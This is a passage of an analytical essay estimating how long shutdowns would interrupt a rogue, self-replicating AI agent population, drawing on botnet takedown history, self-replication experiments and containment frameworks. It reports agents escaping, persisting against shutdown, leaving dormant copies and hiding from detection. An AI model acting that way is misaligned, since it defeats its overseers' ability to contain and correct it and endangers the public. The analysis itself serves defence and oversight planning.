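Agents would also need a steady income, unless they stole everything they ran on. Segerie (2024), in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, asks whether an agent can reliably earn $1 an hour if a processor costs $1 an hour to rent. If it can earn more, it can pay for another copy, which can do the same. A shutdown would interrupt this income as well as the agents, and any money in accounts that only the lost copies could open would be gone. The spammers who rented Srizbi could switch to Cutwail, but agents that lost their servers would have to find their own customers again, and the seizures of attack-for-hire sites suggest that many customers would not return.

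Human helpers would remove much of this disadvantage. *Personality Self-Replicators* predicts that some people would help for money, out of conviction or because an agent persuaded them. One helper with a bank account and a passport could rent servers as easily as a spammer did in 2008. But police can find and arrest helpers, so a population that relied on a few of them could be interrupted for months, as the Upatre malware was after the arrests in Moscow.

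An agent itself can't go to prison, so the fear of arrest that seems to have put off some customers of attack-for-hire sites wouldn't stop it from trying again.

### Constant skilled work and identical copies

With more skilled attention, botnet operators might have avoided some of their mistakes, such as leaving Rustock without a fallback. Agents could work on such problems at any hour. Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech professor who co-wrote a study of the Mirai botnet, told Engadget for *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that Mirai already ran on many types of device, but people had to do the work of adding each new type. He said an AI could automate that work, although he didn't think Anthropic had demonstrated this "in a compelling way". He expects AI to change the economics of attack and defence rather than produce new kinds of attack.

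The benefit depends on how fast the agents run. At 0.39 tokens a second, the 15 TV boxes would produce about 34,000 tokens in a full day, or roughly 25,000 words, which a person could read in a couple of hours. After losing its data-centre processors, a population might still have thousands of copies on household devices, but each would work extremely slowly. "Round-the-clock skilled work" describes agents that still have good hardware, which a shutdown might remove.

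Surviving copies would help a rogue AI population recover. Every agent with its own model would have the same general abilities, so losing nine out of ten copies wouldn't remove any skill from the population. In a botnet, the operators and controllers held the knowledge of how to run it, and the bots had almost none. In the *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* experiment, single attempts to break into a machine often failed, but other copies kept trying until one succeeded. The paper credits this resilience to the lack of a single point of failure. Some losses would still be permanent, because survivors would have only the passwords, account details and addresses of other copies that they had received before the shutdown.

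Identical copies also share their weaknesses. A flaw that lets defenders shut down one copy would probably let them shut down the rest, and a recognisable pattern of traffic could identify them all, as Srizbi's network fingerprint identified its bots. Copies that adapted to their surroundings would gradually become less alike. The Anthropic researchers say agents are getting better at passing on such adaptations, so defenders couldn't rely on shared weaknesses for long.

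### Could anyone shut down the whole population?

The debate over this question began before agents could do much of what it assumed. In May 2024, Segerie argued that once an open model could earn enough to support itself, replicate and adapt to avoid shutdown, it would probably be too late to stop it, because the weights would already be on file-sharing networks and the population could spread again from a single surviving location. He expected early, less adaptable versions to be stoppable if they caused enough disruption. For versions that could adapt fully, he estimated a 60 percent chance of an irreversible process and a gradual loss of control.

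METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, was another early source of the concern. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, cites METR's 2024 work for the point that replication would let AI systems operate beyond human control and oversight. The survey goes further and says that shutting down servers would become ineffective once replication was reliable, which is too strong as a general statement. A shutdown would still remove the copies on those servers and any scarce processors they used. It would be ineffective only against a population that had enough copies elsewhere and could replace what it lost.

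Critics in 2024 replied that rogue agents would have to live at the fringes of society and fight off constant countermeasures. To stay relevant, they would also have to improve as fast as the leading AI companies' models, with far less computing power. If they grew large enough to spend a lot of money, they would attract police attention. Superintelligent systems might manage all this, but the critics doubted that models of roughly human ability could. They worried more about the millions of models people would be using deliberately, some for sensitive work.

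The botnet record supports part of the critics' case. Constant pressure wore down particular operations, such as Troyak, much more reliably than it reduced total crime. Rogue agents would also have to spend some of their limited computing power on surviving, whereas a spammer's bots ran on electricity that the victims paid for. Hijacked devices would give agents free electricity too, but so far agents run very slowly on such devices.

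In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* was still closer to the critics' view of what current models can do. Bengio and colleagues judged long-term autonomous operation "not yet feasible" and found that models had shown persistence, meaning they kept operating despite attempts to shut them down, only in certain laboratory settings. In one such test, a model copied what it had been told were its own code and weights to new servers. They saw a large gap between these demonstrations and robust persistence, but noted that the length of tasks agents can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

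Some of that evidence was soon out of date. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes a commentator, Casanova-Mazet, on a test in which models hack a machine and copy themselves to it. Within a year, the success rate rose from 6 to 81 percent for Anthropic's leading models and from 0 to 33 percent for OpenAI's. The Hugging Face incident followed in July. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of that kind could take over the whole internet "with a persistent botnet".

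Security specialists disagree about how much these events prove. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, blamed lax security for the July incident and told Gulf News that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do". Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne called it negligence. Neither objection has much bearing on recovery, because agents that escaped through lax security could be just as hard to remove as those that escaped through skill.

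Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, made a more relevant criticism of Anthropic's October study, calling it an "interesting technical paper with more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). The experiments support his criticism for the present, since no small model completed the whole sequence and the researchers had left the devices open to entry. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said in the same article that the chance of AI models spreading on their own is "not zero, but nor is it guaranteed".

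Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates AI models, told Engadget that he would have started to worry around the summer of 2027, slightly later than Anthropic. The timing is less uncertain than whether the small models that fit on badly protected devices will be good enough to rebuild a population after most of it is gone.

It is also unclear who would carry out a shutdown that had to cover many hosts. Two companies could disconnect McColo because all its traffic went through them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that no party has the authority to enforce a shutdown across systems with many different owners. The example of the Conficker working group suggests companies and governments can cooperate without such an authority, but its members had the specific job of registering a known list of domain names every day. There would be no such list for agents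 that had their own models and didn't need to contact a controller.

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three options that might remain if a globally distributed AI posed an imminent, catastrophic threat: an electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI built to fight the rogue one. The first two would do enormous harm to the public, so a government would have to be desperate to try them.

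A less drastic option is to clean the infected machines, which nobody managed to do on a large scale in the first weeks after McColo went offline. According to NDTV, internet providers that quarantined homes infected with Mirai and notified the customers cleared 92 percent of infections in 14 days, compared with 74 percent without notification. Cleaning would matter more against AI agents than against McColo's botnets, because a working model left on an infected device could start spreading again without anyone's instructions. At the 92 percent rate, 8 percent of the devices would still be infected after 14 days.

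## How long would a shutdown interrupt a rogue AI population?

By December 2026, nobody appeared to have reported a hosting shutdown against a rogue AI population, so estimates of the interruption are inferred from botnets and other criminal services. Those cases suggest the interruption would last a few days if the agents had accounts and backups elsewhere, and weeks or months if they had to replace scarce processors. If every copy was on the affected host, the population would not return.

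The absence of cases is unsurprising, because nobody has confirmed that a rogue AI population exists. Sourbut wrote in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (October 2026) that AI agents had already broken into other people's systems and out of restricted ones, but that a full escape remained hypothetical. After outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US Federal Aviation Administration in November, the homeland security secretary said a contact suspected a superintelligent AI was responsible. IBTimes UK reports that investigations pointed to ordinary causes, including a router installation and a software bug.

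The cases closest to a rogue AI population involved AI agents that people controlled. Criminals built the agent that Symantec caught in its decoy system. Știrile ProTV's *Atacuri cibernetice cu ajutorul IA. 14 companii, vizate în două săptămâni* describes another agent, which broke into a European telecoms company and 13 affiliated firms in about two weeks. Anna Pham, whose nonprofit Malbear Labs discovered it, said the agent was not rogue and had done what its operator set it up to do. Neither account gives a recovery time, and whether either agent returned after a shutdown would have depended partly on the people running it.

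### Four reference ranges

The recovery times from earlier cases fall into four ranges. The last column gives the kind of AI population that each range fits best.

| Recovery time | What recovered, or didn't | Closest AI population |
|---|---|---|
| Hours to days | Cutwail's activity after the loss of Real Host; most attack-for-hire sites that returned | Agents that call a hosted model and have spare accounts and copies of their files |
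| Weeks | Srizbi's and Mega-D's controllers | Agents with their own model and some surviving copies, but no spare processors |
| Months | Total spam after McColo; Upatre's domain names after the Moscow arrests | Several populations counted together, or one that relied on a few human helpers |
| Never | Nearly half of the seized attack-for-hire services; the older version of Srizbi | Agents whose only copies, or only source of a model, went offline |

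Agents that call a hosted model could return within hours because they would lose little that takes time to replace. Having accounts ready would be the hard part, because current models can't reliably pass identity checks. The agents would probably need stolen accounts or a human helper.

Two to four weeks is probably too short an estimate for agents that run their own model. Srizbi's operators needed a few servers and domain names, and their infected PCs then reconnected by themselves. Agents that had lost their processors would have to find another suitable machine for every copy they wanted to replace.

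The range of months comes mainly from total spam, which recovered partly because the surviving botnets took over customers. Total rogue AI activity could recover in the same way if several populations competed for the same stolen accounts or paid work, but not if there were only one population.

A shutdown is most likely to end a rogue AI population permanently in the short period after a capable system escapes but before it has set up backup infrastructure. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) calls this period the "self-exfiltration window". Losing one host during that window could end it. At the other extreme, the paper describes a swarm of modestly capable agents spread over cloud servers and household devices. Closing one host might not visibly interrupt such a swarm, much as sanctions had no visible effect on Stark Industries.

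### A simple formula for regrowth

Suppose a share *s* of the agents survives a shutdown, the survivors need *L* days to find new servers, and their number then doubles every *d* days. The population regains its earlier size after:

> *L* + *d* × log₂(1/*s*) days

The logarithm is the number of doublings the population needs to return to its original size. A population cut to a quarter needs two, and one cut to a third needs about 1.6. Nobody has measured any of the three inputs for a rogue AI population, so all the values below are assumptions. The table sets *L* to zero.

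| Share surviving (assumed) | Doubling daily (assumed) | Doubling weekly (assumed) | Doubling every 30 days (assumed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.6 days | 11.1 days | 48 days |
| 10% | 3.3 days | 23.3 days | 100 days |
| 1% | 6.6 days | 46.5 days | 199 days |

If a rogue AI population takes two weeks to find new servers, as Srizbi's operators did, and then doubles every week, it would return to its original size in about 25 days with one third of its agents surviving the shutdown, or about 60 days with 1 percent surviving. The two-week figure is also an assumption, since agents might find servers faster or slower than criminals did in 2008.

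Halving the number of surviving agents lengthens recovery by only one doubling time. If the population doubles weekly, a shutdown that leaves 1 percent of the agents delays recovery by just seven days more than one that leaves 2 percent.

If the population was already growing at this rate before the shutdown, it would permanently stay behind where it would have been by the time it took to recover, which is 11 days in the first example and 46.5 days in the last.

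The formula fits the spam record badly. Google's figures show spam falling to 30 percent of its earlier level and recovering after 18 to 20 weeks, which implies that it doubled every 10 to 12 weeks. But MessageLabs saw spam double in one week in late November 2008. 42 of the 100 Zeus controllers lost when Troyak went offline were back within two days, but the count then stalled. These operations recovered quickly at first because their operators were reconnecting machines they already had, and building new capacity took longer.

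Steady doubling has the opposite pattern, with most of the recovery coming late. If 1 percent of the population survived and doubled weekly, it would still be at only 8 percent of its original size after three weeks. Full recovery would take 46.5 days, and the population would lose the equivalent of 36.5 days of normal activity. That is 78 percent of normal activity over the period, compared with about a third for spam by Google's count. The doubling formula fits agents that have to acquire every machine afresh better than it fits a population with idle copies waiting to reconnect.

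It also assumes that the survivors try to regrow. Spammers had a financial reason to return, but AI agents might not. In September 2026, the Associated Press reported sceptics' argument that agents described as rogue had been pursuing goals set by people. An agent that escaped a test to complete a task might stop when the task was over. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reports that the UK AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests, even though success rates rose from 5 to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025. The paper adds that training agents for longer tasks may give them a reason to keep themselves running.

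### How fast copies spread in the laboratory

In the experiments in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, each copy took 30 to 60 minutes, and one model copied itself through three machines in succession in 2 hours 41 minutes. Zhou and Freeman estimated 28 to 150 hours per new host for slow household devices. At that rate, the population would double every 1.2 to 6.3 days if every host set up another and none were lost.

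Getting hosting outside these tests would be much harder. In the first study, each target had a single deliberate weakness, no security defences and processors that could run the model, and the agent was told which machine to attack. The researchers expect that finding suitable machines on the open internet would probably be the main bottleneck. Tom's Hardware makes a similar criticism of Anthropic's household-device tests. Reuters' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that Anthropic expected such systems to replicate slowly.

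These experiments measured how quickly agents could add copies, but not how quickly they would lose them. The first study ended after three machines, so it doesn't show how long the copies would have lasted. A doubling time depends on both rates. The examples assume weekly doubling, a round number near the slow end of the household-device estimates, but the true doubling time could be far longer.

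### Growth before anyone notices

Defenders can't shut down a population until they discover it. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI, which was running the agents, noticed on 19 July, 8 to 11 days after their first actions. AND Magazine's *The Intruder That Answers To No One* dates the break-in to 11–13 July, while Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* has the attack starting on 8 July.

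This is close to the median of 10 days that companies take to detect an intrusion, a figure from the security company Mandiant cited in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. A population that doubled weekly would grow 2.2-fold in 8 days and threefold in 11. If defenders removed two thirds of the agents after 11 days, the population would only return to its starting size.

OpenAI had records of what its own agents had been doing. A hosting company that believed its customer was legitimate would have fewer records and less reason to check them, so the delay could be much longer for a population on rented servers.

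### Could repeated shutdowns hold the population down?

Repeated shutdowns would hold the population down if the interval between them were no longer than the recovery time. The table shows the factor by which the population changes from one shutdown to the next, again assuming that it doubles weekly and starts regrowing immediately. A value below 1 means that it shrinks each time.

| Interval between shutdowns (assumed) | One third survive (assumed) | 10% survive (assumed) | 1% survive (assumed) |
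|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | × 0.67 | × 0.20 | × 0.02 |
| 14 days | × 1.33 | × 0.40 | × 0.04 |
| 28 days | × 5.33 | × 1.60 | × 0.16 |

If a rogue AI population doubled every week, weekly shutdowns that left a third of the agents running would reduce it from 10,000 to less than one in 23 weeks. If the same shutdowns came every two weeks, the population would grow by a third over each two-week cycle.

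Later shutdowns would probably catch a smaller share of the agents than the first, contrary to the assumption above, because the survivors would be on hosts that defenders had missed or couldn't reach. If two thirds survived each shutdown, defenders would have to act every four days. Botnet operators also improved their backup arrangements after losing McColo. On the other hand, Troyak ran out of networks willing to carry it after about a week of disconnections, so repeated action can become easier when every provider knows what to look for.

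Steady removal may be more practical than occasional large shutdowns. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, a theoretical paper from Harvard University and NTT Research, describe growth as additions minus losses. An agent counts as a member of the population only if it is running and can help add others, so a copied file of weights doesn't count. Over each interval, the change is:

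> change in *N* = *N* × (*κp* − *μ*)

Here *N* is the number of agents, *p* is the chance that an attempt to add agents succeeds, *κ* is the average number each existing agent adds after a success, and *μ* is the share of agents lost. For example, if each agent makes one attempt a day, succeeds 15 percent of the time and adds one agent per success, while 5 percent of agents are lost each day, the population grows by 10 percent a day and doubles in about a week. Growth would stop if defenders raised daily losses from 5 to 15 percent.

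### When too few agents survive

The doubling formula implies that any remnant, however small, eventually recovers. This follows if each agent works alone, because the chance of success is then the same in a group of ten as in a group of ten thousand. Crawley and Tanaka argue that it may not hold if agents work together. A large group can divide up a difficult break-in and share what it finds, so *p* rises with *N*. There may then be a critical size below which the population loses agents faster than it adds them, which ecologists call a strong Allee effect.

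In the paper's illustration, 16 agents succeed 10 percent of the time but need a 20 percent success rate to replace their losses. Each doubling of the population reduces the failure rate by only about 2.4 percent, so it takes about 463 agents to reach the required rate. By the same equation, a population of 1,000 would succeed 22 percent of the time and grow. A shutdown that removed 90 percent of it would leave 100 agents, which would succeed 16 percent of the time and die out without further action. Under the simple formula, with weekly doubling, the population would recover fully in 23 days.

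The threshold is very sensitive to the inputs. Increasing the share of agents lost by a quarter raises it from 463 to about 2,900 agents, so even the original population of 1,000 would decline. Crawley and Tanaka present the theory as a toy model and don't claim that any current population is near a threshold. The evidence for their success curve comes from other kinds of task, and they note that OpenAI's published results for teams of agents on cybersecurity tasks cover at most 16 agents.

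They also assume that resources don't run out and that the share of agents lost stays constant. After a shutdown, suitable servers would probably be scarcer and defenders would be searching for the remaining agents, so a remnant might do worse than the equation predicts. A more capable open model would have the opposite effect, because better agents lower the critical size. A remnant too small to recover might become viable when its agents switched to a new model.

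If cooperation matters this much, cutting communication between agents could work almost as well as removing them. In the illustration, splitting 1,000 agents into ten isolated groups of 100 would put every group below the threshold. Nobody has tested this, and agents could find other ways to communicate.

### What defenders could do with the time

An interruption helps most if defenders use it to remove the surviving AIs or close the routes by which they spread. Gruetzemacher divides the response to an out-of-control AI into two steps. Containment stops it operating by cutting off the data centres, networks or power it depends on. Threat neutralisation then removes it before anyone restores those services. He writes that lifting containment without neutralising the threat essentially "resets the clock".

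Srizbi's history supports this order. FireEye kept the stranded bots idle for two weeks in November 2008, but the operators regained control long before Microsoft added Srizbi to its removal tool in February 2009. If Microsoft had added it during those two weeks, the operators would have had far fewer bots to reconnect to.

The formula gives a rough estimate for doing both steps. Suppose a shutdown leaves one third of the agents and containment stops them copying themselves for 14 days. In that time, internet providers clean 92 percent of the machines the agents are on, the rate they achieved for home devices infected with Mirai, leaving fewer than 3 percent of the original agents. With weekly doubling, the population needs another 37 days to recover, so the interruption lasts about 51 days instead of 11. Cleaning might work much less well against agents that changed their methods to avoid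 it.

Defenders could also use the time to fix the security flaws that agents had exploited, cancel stolen passwords and warn hosting companies. These measures make it harder to add new agents, which lengthens the population's doubling time. Once more than half of the agents are gone, doubling the doubling time delays recovery more than halving the number of survivors does. If 1 percent survive, for example, slowing growth from weekly to fortnightly doubling delays recovery by another 46.5 days, compared with seven days for halving the number of survivors.

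A seizure would help more than a disconnection, since investigators could search the servers for the addresses and account details of other copies.

Containment itself causes harm, which increases the longer it lasts. Gruetzemacher divides responses into three classes of increasing severity. The first includes closing a single data centre, the second includes shutting down cloud regions or parts of the network, and the third includes cutting power or other critical infrastructure. He suggests using the more severe classes only when an incident threatens roughly as much damage as the response would cause. Disconnecting McColo in 2008 inconvenienced few legitimate customers, but shutting down a large cloud region would affect many businesses within minutes. Defenders might therefore have much less time to clean up after a shutdown of a major cloud provider than they had after McColo.

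An adversarial AI could also leave dormant copies on ordinary devices and restart them when the restrictions ended. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that this would require long-term planning and strong hacking or persuasion skills. He proposes bringing data centres back in a restricted "safe mode" so they can be checked. The surest alternative is to keep the restrictions in place indefinitely or replace the equipment, but he thinks governments are unlikely to do either unless the damage is close to existential.

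His framework does not cover detection and verification, and he says the response should still work if they function poorly. That may be true of the initial shutdown, but it is less plausible for the second step, because officials would have to verify that the agents were gone before lifting containment. He limits the framework to catastrophic incidents, which may be easier to detect, but a population that had just lost most of its agents could look much less dangerous than it was.

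### Why recovery would be harder to see than spam

Spam was easy to measure because it had to reach strangers, so any mail company could count it, and many did so independently. A rogue AI population would have no obvious output that outsiders could count in the same way. Its agents might do ordinary paid work, mine cryptocurrency or sit idle, and only the hosts or model companies they used would see most of this.

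Copying leaves traces, including large file transfers, heavy processor use and network scanning. But *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* notes that ordinary AI companies also move large models and run them on rented servers. The copies in its experiments were set up differently each time and transferred by several methods, so defenders couldn't rely on one fingerprint the way Mori and colleagues did with Srizbi.

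Even a company with full records of its own agents can miss what they did. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents after an automated search of about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests. In August, it identified a set of transcripts it had missed, which revealed a fourth incident from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. In late September, OpenAI was still notifying organisations that its agents might have affected, according to Tom's Guide. It had contacted more than 100 by then and expected to find others.

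Decoy systems are the closest equivalent to a spam trap. TechRadar reports that Symantec's decoy received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of internet addresses, but Symantec didn't say how many attackers sent them. As with Srizbi, the number of addresses isn't the number of machines, and one agent could send thousands of requests. A decoy also attracts only agents that are searching for new systems, so a population that had stopped expanding would disappear from the count even if it was still running.

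A model company could count the agents on its own accounts more accurately, but if they moved to a competitor, its count would fall as if the shutdown had worked. The count would also leave out agents running their own models. The early weeks of a slow recovery would be especially easy to mistake for a successful shutdown. If 1 percent of a population of 10,000 survived and doubled weekly, only 200 agents would exist after one week and 400 after two, scattered across the internet. Defenders who saw no activity for two weeks would have little basis for judging whether the population was gone.
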